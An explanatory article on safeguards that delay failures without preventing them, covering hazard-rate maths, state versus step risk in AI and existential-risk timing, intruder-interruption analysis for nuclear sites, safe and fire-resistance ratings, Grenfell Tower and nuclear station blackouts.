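# Safety measures that delay failure without preventing it

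## What does it mean to delay a failure rather than prevent it?

A delay measure is a safeguard that makes a failure happen later but leaves its cause in place. A fire door, for example, holds back a fire for a time, but it burns through if nobody puts the fire out. Delay measures are a kind of partial safeguard, meaning one that lowers the chance, speed or damage of a failure without ruling it out. Engineers have long used them in buildings and industrial plants. Questions about how to use them now arise in artificial intelligence (AI) safety too, because the safeguards on present AI systems are largely partial. The added time is useful when someone notices the problem and acts before the time runs out. The measure does harm when people believe the failure has been prevented and take risks as a result.

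Suppose a boat sinks once it has taken on 12,000 litres of water, and a hole in its hull lets in 100 litres a minute. It sinks after 120 minutes. A pump that removes 60 litres a minute cuts the net inflow to 40, so the boat sinks after 300 minutes instead. If the crew radios at once for a rescue vessel that takes 200 minutes to arrive, they survive only because of the pump.

A pump on a leaking boat delays the sinking, but the hole is still there and the water is still rising. Prevention removes the cause of a failure, such as by patching the hole. Mitigation reduces the damage from a failure without changing its likelihood or timing. For example, a life raft lets the crew escape, but the boat still sinks at the same time.

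A larger pump makes the line between delay and prevention harder to draw. At 100 litres a minute, the water stops rising and the boat floats for as long as the pump runs. When the fuel runs out, the water rises as fast as it would have without a pump, and a hull that was dry has 120 minutes left. So even this pump only delays the sinking for as long as the fuel lasts. A patch can come loose too, so in practice the distinction is partly one of degree, but the pump has to keep running because it leaves open the leak that a patch would close.

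The useful margin is the part of the added time that exceeds what the crew needs to detect the problem and act on it. The 60-litre pump adds 180 minutes. Without it the crew is 80 minutes short of rescue, so the first 80 added minutes close that gap and the remaining 100 are useful margin. Each minute the leak goes unnoticed reduces that margin by a minute. A pump that removed only 30 litres a minute would delay the sinking to about 171 minutes, but it would provide no useful margin because the rescue vessel would arrive half an hour late.

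Now suppose that having a pump changes how the crew behaves. Without one, the crew would have stayed within 100 minutes of rescue and survived a leak, even if the boat sank. With the pump on board, it sails to waters where rescue takes 320 minutes. The boat leaks and sinks after 300 minutes, and the crew drowns because having the pump led it to sail too far out. This is false assurance, which means having more confidence in a measure than it warrants and therefore taking risks one would otherwise avoid. A crew that knows how long the boat will stay afloat and how long rescue will take can reasonably sail somewhat further out. If it goes to where rescue takes 150 minutes, it deliberately uses part of the time the pump adds and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

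### Yearly risk and long survival

Anyone on board the leaking boat can work out when it will sink, but for most failures nobody can predict the time. A pressure vessel may burst this year or in thirty years, and a safeguard on it changes the odds. Analysts describe such cases with the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time given that no failure has happened yet. This rate can vary with conditions. For example, *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) applies the idea to collisions, using a rate that depends on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings and is higher in dangerous situations than in harmless ones.

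The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. At a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of surviving two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Over 50 years it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

If a safeguard cuts a constant yearly risk of failure from 10% to 5%, the mean time to failure doubles from 10 years to 20, because the mean is one divided by the yearly risk. But the chance of surviving 50 years rises only from about 0.5% to about 7.7%. Two years at 5% carry almost the same risk as one year at 10% (0.95 × 0.95 is 0.9025), so the safeguard roughly doubles the time it takes to reach any given chance of failure. The system now reaches a 99.5% chance of failure by about year 103 instead of year 50. The mean also overstates how long most systems last, since at either rate nearly two thirds fail before reaching it.

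The safeguard is still useful. It raises the chance of surviving ten years from 35% to 60%, and if the owner will scrap the machine after ten years, survival beyond that doesn't matter. The same halving of risk helps a lot over a short exposure but hardly at all over a very long one.

A system that carries some risk of failure every year can still last forever. Suppose the yearly risks are independent and each is below 1. The chance that the system never fails is then above zero if and only if the risks add up to a finite sum.

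The proof starts from the fact that the chance of surviving a year with risk p, which is 1 − p, is at most e^(−p). The chance of surviving the first n years is therefore at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the risks in those years. If that sum grows without limit, this bound falls to zero, so failure is eventually certain. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining risks total less than one half. The chance of failing after that year cannot exceed their total, so the system has a better than even chance of lasting forever from there. There are finitely many earlier years, and the system can survive each of them, so its overall chance of never failing is above zero.

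A risk that starts at 10% and halves every year meets the condition. The yearly risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%, and the product of the survival chances settles at about 81%. Nearly all the danger lies in the first few years. A risk can keep falling and still not meet the condition, however. Suppose it is 10% in the first year, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third, and so on. The risk falls towards zero, but the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Failure is then certain eventually, although it may take an extremely long time. The chance of surviving a million years is still a little under a quarter.

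| Yearly risk | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, constant | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 5%, constant | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 10%, divided by the number of the year | 74% | 63% | 59% | 0 |
| 10%, halving each year | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same condition in continuous time to existential catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They draw the hazard rate as a curve over time and call the area under it cumulative risk. The probability of survival is e raised to minus that area, so long-term survival is possible only if the area is finite. If the hazard rate falls as a power of time, t^(−κ), then κ must be greater than 1. A civilisation that stopped developing while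 its hazard rate was still positive would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. They illustrate this with a world set back to its state in 1924. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

Toby Ord gives a gentler version in his book *The Precipice*, which Michael Aird's *What is existential security* (2020) quotes at length. At a constant 1% risk per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.46%. Each further cut may take more effort than the last. Ord argues that constant effort can still produce a falling risk, because some actions, such as building institutions that manage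 risk, lower the danger in many later periods at once. Growth can also make risk fall over time. In Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, disasters wipe out some populations early on, but exponentially growing populations become safer as they get larger, and some of them have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

Most purposes don't require perpetual survival. Aird points out that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years, so a constant risk is tolerable if it is small enough and the exposure eventually ends. Sandberg warns that when events are strongly correlated, a survival curve shows only the average and can hide the extremes. If 100 boats each have a 50% chance of lasting the decade and their fates are independent, about 50 will still be afloat when it ends. If they all share a design that is equally likely to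 be sound or fatally flawed, the average is still 50, but either all of them will survive or none will.

### Risks of a situation and risks of a passage

The danger discussed so far recurs every year, but some dangers do not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk comes from moving from one situation to another. A boat anchored off an open coast faces a state risk, since every night brings some chance of a storm. If it has to cross a sandbar to reach harbour, the crossing is a step risk that it faces once.

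The value of delay differs between state risks and step risks. At anchor, a stronger cable lowers the nightly risk and so postpones the likely wreck, but a long stay is still unsafe, and the extra time is useful mainly as a chance to leave. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of asteroids. Without any effort at deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029, so there is some reason to deal with a state risk as soon as possible. For a step risk, according to the same entry, there is no presumption for or against postponement. A crossing that has a 10% chance of wrecking the boat today has the same chance next week, unless the tide is better or the crew has used the week to survey the channel.

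Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model relates the two kinds of risk. In it, the danger per unit of time is proportional to the speed of technological development raised to some power ζ. Moving faster also shortens the time spent at each level of technology, so with policy held fixed, the total risk of covering a given stretch of development is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 0, the danger per unit of time does not depend on speed, which is pure state risk, and going half as fast doubles the total. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total, as with a series of dangerous experiments that each have a fixed chance of disaster whatever their date. If ζ is 2, going half as fast halves the total. Stopping differs from slowing down because a society that never runs the later experiments avoids their risks, while one that runs them later only postpones those risks.

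Many real decisions involve both kinds of risk, because people wait in one danger while they prepare for another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) examines this problem for superintelligent AI. McAleese treats its creation as a step risk and guesses that it would have had a 50% chance of ending in existential catastrophe had it happened in 2022. He also guesses that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting, however, carries state risks. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes come to about one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, so if they were the only other danger, a year's delay would be well worth it. Delay would do more harm than good if the other dangers of a year without superintelligence came to more than about 1%. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the steady one point a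 year is the weakest of them, since he also allows that research may bring diminishing returns. Even if the numbers change, it makes sense to wait as long as another year reduces the step risk by more than it adds in state risk.

People who accept that rule can still disagree about timing because they disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no alien civilisations, which suggests that something stops civilisations before they spread among the stars. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be visible, so she argues that the absence of visible civilisations points to dangers other than AI, probably earlier ones, and that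 waiting may be less safe than it looks. Her argument depends on contested assumptions about how to reason from our own existence, and it provides no figure for McAleese's comparison.

The same disagreement appears in more recent proposals. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. The plan treats superintelligence as a step that people can postpone but not avoid, and it makes sense only if they use the years to prepare. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and compares the step to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Such a patient faces a high state risk while waiting, so even a dangerous operation can be worth having soon. Under many of his assumptions, it is best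 to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so that the delay comes immediately before the step.

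## When does a delay leave enough time to act?

The crew of a leaking boat soon notices the water and can radio for help, but guards at a nuclear site may not notice an intruder who is trying to stay hidden. A wall that takes him an hour to break through is little use if nobody is watching it, because he can work undisturbed. Engineers who protect such sites therefore count a barrier's delay only from the moment someone detects the intruder, and only if guards can reach him before he finishes.

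Much of this approach comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy. Sandia's *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) names detection, delay and response as functions that a protection system must provide. It also names deterrence but sets it aside. Sandia's later teaching material for the International Training Course, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), explains the problem with analysing delay or detection alone. Analysts who only compare the total delay with the guards' response time ignore the possibility that the alarm sounds late or never. If they only calculate the chance that some sensor detects the intruder, they may count an alarm that comes seconds before he reaches his target.

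The response time runs from a sensor's first signal until the guards are in position. The signal has to reach a control room, where an operator checks, often on a camera, whether the cause is an intruder or an animal. The operator then calls the guards, who collect their weapons, start their vehicles, drive to the spot and take up positions. Time lost at any of these steps, including the operator's check, uses up part of the delay.

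A real alarm is no use if the operator dismisses it, so the course defines the probability of detection as the product of three probabilities: that the sensor picks up the intruder, that the signal gets through, and that the operator judges it correctly. Suppose a sensor picks up 95% of intruders, the line carries 99% of its signals, and the operator recognises 80% of the real ones. The probability of detection is then about 75%, and a perfect sensor would raise it only to about 79%.

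*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) compares the intruder's timeline with the guards' and gives three reasons the guards may arrive too late: the first alarm may come late, the barriers beyond it may be too weak, or the guards may respond slowly. Each problem has a different remedy, and money spent on the wrong one may achieve nothing.

### Which alarms come early enough

Detection is timely if the response can finish before the failure does. On any route to a target, the critical detection point is the last sensor at which the remaining delay is longer than the response time. An alarm at that sensor or an earlier one gives the guards time to intervene. The same comparison applies when the responders are an AI company's staff and the barrier is a filter that a persistent user will eventually get past.

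Suppose a saboteur wants to destroy equipment in a vault. He needs 60 seconds to get through a fence, then 120 to get through a wall, and then 180 to get through the vault. There is a sensor at the start of each barrier, and the guards need 240 seconds to respond.

| Sensor at the start of | Chance of detection | Delay still ahead | Useful margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 360 s | 120 s |
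| Wall | 0.9 | 300 s | 60 s |
| Vault | 0.99 | 180 s | none (60 s short) |

Only the fence and wall sensors are timely, so the wall sensor is the critical detection point. The saboteur gets past both undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the guards have a 0.95 chance of interrupting him. The vault sensor is the most reliable of the three, but it doesn't raise that chance, because guards who set out when it sounds arrive a minute after he has finished.

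Doubling the fence's delay to 120 seconds doesn't change the chance of interruption. An alarm at the fence already gave the guards enough time, and the extra minute has passed by the time the saboteur reaches the wall. Doubling the vault's delay to 360 seconds gives the guards enough time to respond to an alarm at the vault, which raises the chance of interruption to 0.9995 and cuts the saboteur's chance of success from one in 20 to one in 2,000. Just over a minute of extra delay at the vault would have been enough.

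If the barriers stay as they were but the wall sensor is removed, the total delay is still 360 seconds, two minutes more than the guards need. The probability that the saboteur trips an alarm somewhere is still 0.995. But the chance of interrupting him falls to 0.5, because only the fence sensor now sounds in time. An inspector who checked total delay and total detection separately would therefore pass the site, even though half of all attacks would succeed.

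A saboteur who knows the site will change tactics at the critical detection point. According to the course, he tries to minimise detection before that point and delay after it. While nobody has seen him, he can move slowly to avoid the sensors, but once the guards can no longer arrive in time, he may as well use explosives to save time. Extra delay is therefore most dependable close to the target, after as many sensors as possible.

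In one of the course's examples, a saboteur has to get past a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door before he can wreck a pump. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, and their chance of interrupting him is 0.64. The instructors raise the chance to 0.9973 by improving the outer door's sensor, adding 30 seconds to the time needed to wreck the pump, and cutting the response time to 40 seconds, but they note that the site probably doesn't need all three changes. Adding the 30 seconds at the pump would by itself raise the chance to about 0.89. Cutting the response time alone would have the same effect, because either change gives the guards enough time to respond to an alarm at the wall, but not to one at the inner door.

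These figures describe a single route, and a typical facility has hundreds. The course rates the whole site by the route with the lowest chance of interruption, assuming that an intruder will find it. If a side door has no sensor, the guards may have no chance of interrupting an intruder who uses it, however well protected the main entrance is.

### Uncertain times

If an analysis assumes fixed times, a few seconds can decide the result. In another of the course's examples, the chance of interruption is 0.6 if the guards take six minutes and zero if they take seven. Real guards and intruders vary in how long they take. Bennett (1977), in *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), gave a method that accounts for this variation and that an analyst could run on a pocket calculator.

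Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. For a single sensor, the probability of interruption is

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

Here P(D) is the probability of detection and P(C) is the probability that the message reaches the guards. The probability of an alarm, P(A), is P(D) × P(C). P(R|A) is the probability that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm.

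To find P(R|A), let T be the time the intruder still needs when the sensor trips and R the guards' response time. The guards arrive in time if T − R is positive. Bennett and Sasser treat T and R as independent and normally distributed, so each follows a bell-shaped curve around its average, and so does T − R. The mean of T − R, μ, is the average of T minus the average of R, and its variance, σ², is the sum of their variances. T is the sum of the times for the remaining tasks, so its mean and variance are the sums of those tasks' means and variances.

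P(R|A) is the share of the curve that lies above zero. Bennett and Sasser approximate it with a formula simple enough for the calculators of the time:

P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

If the guards and the intruder need the same time on average, μ is zero and the guards arrive in time in half of all cases. If the guards are ahead by an average of one standard deviation, σ, they arrive in time in about 85% of cases.

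With several sensors, the analyst adds up the chances for each:

P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + (1 − P(A₁))P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂))P(A₃)P(R|A₃) + …

Each term is the chance that one sensor's alarm is the first to reach the guards, multiplied by the chance that they then arrive in time. An alarm near the target adds only a little to the total, because the guards would arrive in time only if they were unusually fast or the intruder unusually slow.

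The method gives noticeably different results for the fence, wall and vault. Suppose every message gets through and the standard deviation of each time, including the guards' 240 seconds, is 30% of its average.

| Site | Fixed times | Uncertain times |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Fence delay doubled | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Vault delay doubled | 0.9995 | 0.96 |
| Wall sensor removed | 0.50 | 0.56 |

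The drop from 0.95 to 0.79 comes mostly from the wall sensor. Its useful margin is 60 seconds, but the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of about 97 seconds, so guards who respond to that alarm arrive in time in only about 74% of cases. Doubling the fence's delay now helps slightly, because an alarm at the fence no longer guarantees that the guards arrive in time. Doubling the vault's delay is still much better.

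Bennett and Sasser's example shows how much the position of a sensor matters. A saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, forces two locked doors and reaches a vital component. A camera on the open ground detects him with probability 0.3, and each of two later sensors does so with probability 0.97. The guards take four minutes on average to arrive, but he needs only 3.6 more minutes after tripping the first of the later sensors, and six seconds after tripping the second. The chance that the guards interrupt him is therefore only about 0.35. If the camera's chance of detecting him rises to 0.8, the chance of interruption rises to 0.75. If instead the guards arrive in two minutes, it rises to 0.91.

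### What a safe's rating in minutes means

Analysts need to know how long each barrier will hold, and standard tests measure this for safes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), also known as UL 687, defines classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. TL means the safe resists tools, and the number is how many minutes it must resist them in the test.

*Burglary Ratings*, a guide from the retailer Safe and Vault Store, describes how safes are tested for break-in resistance. For a TL-15 rating, testers attack the safe with hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and devices that apply pressure. The safe passes if, after 15 minutes, they have neither opened the door nor cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. For TL-30, they have 30 minutes and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Only time with a tool on the safe counts. The testers also have the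 manufacturer's drawings and can take a safe apart beforehand.

A burglar who must stop, change tools and listen for footsteps will usually need longer than the rated time. The retailer reports that its own technicians often take one to eight hours to break into a safe, which can make the rating look very cautious.

But the rating holds only for the attack in the test. TL-15 and TL-30 cover the door and front face, and a buyer who also wants the back and sides tested needs a class marked X6, such as TL-30X6. Resistance to cutting torches is rated in a separate class. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), which covers buildings, whether a break-in succeeds within a given time depends on the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. A TL-30 safe might hold for hours against one person with a drill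 but for much less than 30 minutes against a crew with a torch. The rating also measures how long a safe resists being opened, and thieves may take the whole safe instead. A safe in these classes must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it.

A safe's rating also doesn't cover whether anyone will respond to a break-in. An alarm that sounds only when the door opens is too late, because the delay is already over. A sensor that detects drilling gives the guards a chance to arrive before the burglar gets in. Without an alarm, the break-in may go unnoticed until the staff return, so over a weekend another 15 minutes of resistance makes little difference.

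The retailer's guideline values, based on conversations with insurers, roughly double when there is an alarm. It suggests keeping up to $200,000 in a TL-15 safe with an alarm and $100,000 without one. For a TL-30 safe, the figures are $375,000 and $195,000. A safe can still prevent a theft without an alarm, because some burglars give up or never try, and someone may happen to pass by. The retailer warns that no safe is burglar-proof and tells customers they are "buying time".

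### When the estimates can mislead

Bennett warned that EASI's usefulness depends on finding the attack sequences that matter and on having data that reflect real conditions. EASI also covers only the guards' arrival, not whether they then stop the intruder. The International Training Course treats that as a separate probability and multiplies the two to get the effectiveness of the whole system. Its instructors call the simple method their students use for this "now-discredited", since practitioners now simulate the fight in detail.

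The assumption that detection, delay and response are independent is more serious. A storm can blind a camera and also slow the guards' vehicles. In the earlier example of a fence, wall and vault with fixed times, suppose that the fence sensor fails on one night in ten, and that the guards take 310 seconds instead of 240 on one night in ten. If these problems occur independently, the average chance of interruption is about 0.90. If the same storms cause both, it falls to about 0.86, even though each part of the system is as reliable as before, because the guards cannot arrive in time on those nights.

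An intruder's choice of method affects both how long he is delayed and how likely he is to be detected. Blasting through a wall is faster than picking a lock but more likely to be heard. An accomplice on the staff could both switch off a sensor and delay the call to the guards.

Bennett and Sasser's formula treats each alarm message as having an independent chance of getting through. In their example that chance is 0.9, and with a two-minute response the result is 0.91. If all the alarms depended on one radio link that either worked or failed for the whole attack, the result could not exceed 0.9 and would be about 0.88. The difference is small here, but it grows as designers add sensors to the same link, because the formula counts each new sensor as another chance of reaching the guards.

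Sandia researchers Williams, Adams and colleagues (2021) criticise the independence assumption in *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering* and propose modelling the connections directly. They represent a hypothetical nuclear plant as a network with layers for data, power and people. If a junction box loses power, every sensor that reports through it stops sending signals. In 64 simulated runs, they cut links at random and found that the number of messages reaching the alarm station did not fall in proportion to the number of broken links. The runs include no intruder, so they don't estimate the probability of interruption, and a real attacker would choose which links to cut. But the model can show which sensors would fail together, which EASI cannot.

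Other researchers keep the structure of EASI and quantify its uncertainties. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) describes an extension by Terao and Suzuki in which the chances of detection, communication and timely arrival all vary. They ran 5,000 trials on an imaginary site and obtained a range of interruption probabilities. With such a range, a manager can see whether a probability estimated at 0.9 is almost certainly between 0.88 and 0.92 or could be as low as 0.7. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* also uses random sampling to estimate the uncertainty, and includes attacks with help from an insider.

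In *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022) at Idaho National Laboratory object that the usual method counts the defence as having failed once the saboteurs finish, although a reactor whose cooling they have wrecked takes time to overheat. This further delay depends on physics rather than on the intruders, and operators can use it to connect portable pumps and generators. In a simulation of four attacks on an imaginary plant, this equipment cut the combined probability of core damage from about 0.63 to 0.26. The equipment was already in position, however, and connecting it would take longer if the crew had to fetch it first. The researchers also use their model to find guard posts a plant could do without. In one case, it could remove four without raising the attackers' chance of success above its original level. The plant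 would then give up its new safety margin and depend on the pumps to make up for having fewer guards.

The usual method assumes statistical independence, which overstates a site's protection whenever one cause can disable several parts at once. Yadav and colleagues call the method conservative, meaning that it tends to understate protection, and give this assumption as one reason, which is doubtful. Simplified times can err in either direction. The International Training Course recommends a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which is cautious, but using average times can make a site look much safer than it is, as in the example where 0.95 became 0.79.

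## How do engineers set the length of a delay and check that it lasts?

Engineers can hope to predict more closely how long a safeguard will hold against a fire, an overheating reactor or a crack in metal than against a saboteur, because a saboteur looks for the weakest way into a site. They still have to work out how much time people need and check that the safeguard provides it. Fire engineers, nuclear regulators and aircraft designers do this in different ways, and each field has had a disaster in which the safeguard did not give people enough time.

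### Escape times and fire ratings

Walls and doors hold back smoke and flames while people leave a burning building and firefighters get to work. To judge whether people can leave in time, designers compare the available safe escape time (how long until conditions become dangerous) with the required safe escape time (how long people need to get out). BSI, the British standards body, states as a basic principle that the available time should exceed the required time by an appropriate margin.

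In *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)*, Cooper and Stroup explain that the time available for escape depends on when the fire is noticed as well as when conditions become hazardous. If smoke makes an office corridor impassable 14 minutes after a fire starts and the alarm sounds after two minutes, people have 12 minutes to get out. They need eight minutes if they take three to react to the alarm and five to walk out.

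Designers often write the requirement as

available time ≥ γ × required time

where γ is a safety factor. Hopkin, Hopkin and Spearpoint warn against confusing this factor with the safety margin, which is the difference between the two times. The office has a factor of 1.5 and a margin of four minutes. A small shop where people have three minutes and need two also has a factor of 1.5, but its margin is only one minute. If the alarm sounded two minutes late, everyone would still get out of the office, but people in the shop would not.

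Engineers need some margin because their estimates are rough. The New Zealand government's *Safety margin in fire safety design* (building.govt.nz) cites limited data on fire spread and evacuation, and says that some of the simplifications engineers use err on the unsafe side.

The walls and doors that protect an escape route get their ratings, in minutes, from a furnace test. Testers heat one side of a sample along a fixed temperature curve. In the Singapore Civil Defence Force's *Clause 3.4 Tests of fire resistance*, the furnace is above 800°C after 30 minutes and above 1,100°C after four hours. According to SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing*, a sample fails if it collapses under its load, lets flames or hot gases through, or if the average temperature on its far side rises by more than 140°C.

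A wall can therefore have three ratings. The Australian Steel Institute's *Fire Testing* gives the example of a wall rated 120/60/30, which must stand for 120 minutes, keep out flames for 60 and limit the heat on its far side for 30. Someone who knew only that it was a two-hour wall might stack boxes against the far side, and the boxes could catch fire long before the wall fell.

The ratings go back to Edwin Sachs, who led the British Fire Prevention Committee. As Law and Bisby (2020) recount in *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance*, Sachs proposed in 1903 that builders stop using the word "fireproof", because he said dishonest traders were using it to sell unsafe materials. He suggested grading construction by how long it resisted fire. Temporary protection would last at least 45 minutes, partial protection 90, and full protection 150.

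Law and Bisby conclude that Sachs meant full protection to survive burnout, so that the structure still stands after everything in the room has burned. Temporary protection would only hold the fire back for a while, which could help people escape or firefighters work. A wall that survives burnout stops the fire from spreading through it even if no firefighters come, whereas a weaker wall only delays the spread. UK guidance still includes both purposes. Law and Bisby find that, under this guidance, buildings with a recommended 30 minutes of fire resistance are not expected to survive burnout, but offices and homes with a longer recommended time are.

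A wall rated at 60 minutes in the furnace may last much longer in a real fire, or fail sooner. One reason is that real fires do not follow the furnace's temperature curve. Their heat depends on how much there is to burn and how much air reaches it. A sparsely furnished room may burn out in 20 minutes, while a room full of plastics may soon become hotter than the furnace. Another reason is that a test sample is only a few metres across, whereas in a building the parts expand and push against each other.

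In the 1920s Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards looked for a way to convert between real fires and furnace time. He burned ordinary contents in real rooms and treated a fire as equivalent to a period in the furnace if the areas under their temperature curves were equal. Law and Bisby quote another fire scientist as saying that this rule has no theoretical justification. A fire at 1,200°C for half an hour has the same area under its curve as one at 600°C for an hour. But radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the hotter fire radiates about eight times as strongly and gives off about four times as much heat in total.

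An American committee under Ira Woolson settled the curve in 1917. Woolson said they were "feeling our way in an entirely unknown field" and predicted that the curve would be hard to change once people had adopted it. It is essentially the same today. UK officials set the number of minutes for each kind of building from assumptions about how severe a fire there would be, according to DCLG's *Compartment sizes, resistance to fire and fire safety*, a government research report. Few people check those assumptions afterwards. Corbett, in *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don’t Get Better with Age*, complains that the US system for reporting fires does not record how rated walls and floors performed. He suspects that they fail more often than his profession likes to admit, but nobody can measure how often without those records.

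### Grenfell Tower

In a block of flats, a wall may be designed to give firefighters time to put out a fire, rather than to give residents time to escape. Designers make each flat a compartment with fire-resisting walls, floors and doors, so that a fire stays inside it until firefighters put it out and residents of other flats can stay put. Such blocks usually have no general alarm, because their designers expect nobody to need to empty the whole building.

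Grenfell Tower, a 25-storey block in London completed in 1974, originally followed these principles. A refurbishment that ended in 2016 covered the outside in panels with a highly combustible plastic core. On 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor flat. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00.54 | A resident reports the fire |
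| 00.59 | The first firefighters arrive |
| 01.09 | The fire breaks out into the cladding |
| 01.14 | Firefighters enter the burning kitchen |
| 01.27 | The fire reaches the roof |
| 01.30 | A caller on floor 22 reports fire entering a flat |
| 01.50 | 168 of the 297 people inside have escaped |
| 02.20 | Smoke in the only staircase now poses a risk to life |
| 02.47 | The incident commander revokes the advice to stay put |

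The firefighters responded about as quickly as the design assumed. They reached the tower in five minutes and soon put out the kitchen fire, but by then the fire had been in the cladding for several minutes. It climbed the outside of the building and came back in through windows and kitchen extractor fans, bypassing the concrete between the flats. Inside, some fire doors held back the smoke, but others stood open because they lacked working self-closing devices, and firefighters broke some down or wedged them open with equipment.

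Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the Grenfell Tower inquiry, concluded that the stay-put strategy had effectively failed by 01.26, according to Inside Housing's *‘Stay put’ failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*. The advice stayed in force for another 81 minutes, although control room staff decided at 02.35 to tell callers to leave. The inquiry found that commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 01.30 and 01.50, while the stairs were still fairly clear, and that this would probably have saved lives. Of the 129 people still inside at 01.50, 59 got out. The fire killed 71 people, including a stillborn child.

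Under national guidance, fire services were meant to plan how to evacuate tall blocks in case compartments failed. The London Fire Brigade had no such plan for Grenfell, and it had not trained its commanders to recognise when an evacuation was needed. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry report* quotes the inquiry's finding that staying put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade. Even if commanders had ordered an evacuation promptly, it would have been hard to carry out, because the tower had no alarm to signal everyone to leave. But the stairs were usable, since 110 people had escaped by 01.31, and they became less usable the longer the brigade waited.

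### Nuclear plants without power

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the material in its fuel is still decaying. Many of the systems that remove this heat need alternating current (AC) from the grid or from on-site diesel generators. A plant that loses both is in a station blackout. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem after numerous reports of emergency diesels failing to start or keep running, according to its *Item A-44*.

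Some cooling systems can run for a time without AC power, using steam from the reactor and electricity from batteries. This gives the crew time to restore it. The NRC warns that if the blackout outlasts these systems, the core could be damaged and the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, could fail.

The US regulation *Loss of all alternating current power* (10 CFR 50.63) requires each nuclear plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified duration and then recover. The rule doesn't give a number of hours, because the duration depends on how many spare generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses grid power, and how long it probably takes to restore it. For most US plants, the duration was four or eight hours.

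As a simplified example of how these factors work together, suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and each of its two generators fails one time in 20, independently of the other. Both fail one time in 400, so the plant has a blackout about once in 8,000 years. If one blackout in ten lasts more than four hours, a plant that can cope for four hours runs out of time about once in 80,000 years. If one in 25 lasts more than eight hours, a plant that can cope for eight runs out about once in 200,000 years. If the generators fail twice as often, these figures fall to 20,000 and 50,000 years, so a plant with less reliable generators must be able to cope for longer to be equally safe.

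Now suppose that a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, and that repairs take a week. The plant then runs out of time at least once in 1,000 years, whether it can cope for four hours or eight. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

The rule requires operators to test some of these times, but not all. If a plant relies on another source of AC, its operator must show by test how long that source takes to start and connect. If it can be ready within ten minutes, the operator doesn't have to analyse how the plant would cope without AC. Otherwise, the operator works out the coping time by analysis, not by test. An operator can test a battery or a pump, but running a reactor without power until the fuel overheats would cause the accident the rule is meant to avoid.

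On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Workers took about nine days to restore outside power to the first two reactors, far longer than eight hours. The cores of three reactors melted within the first four days. At one of these reactors the water had also disabled the batteries, so it lacked even the short delay they should have provided, and its fuel was overheating within hours.

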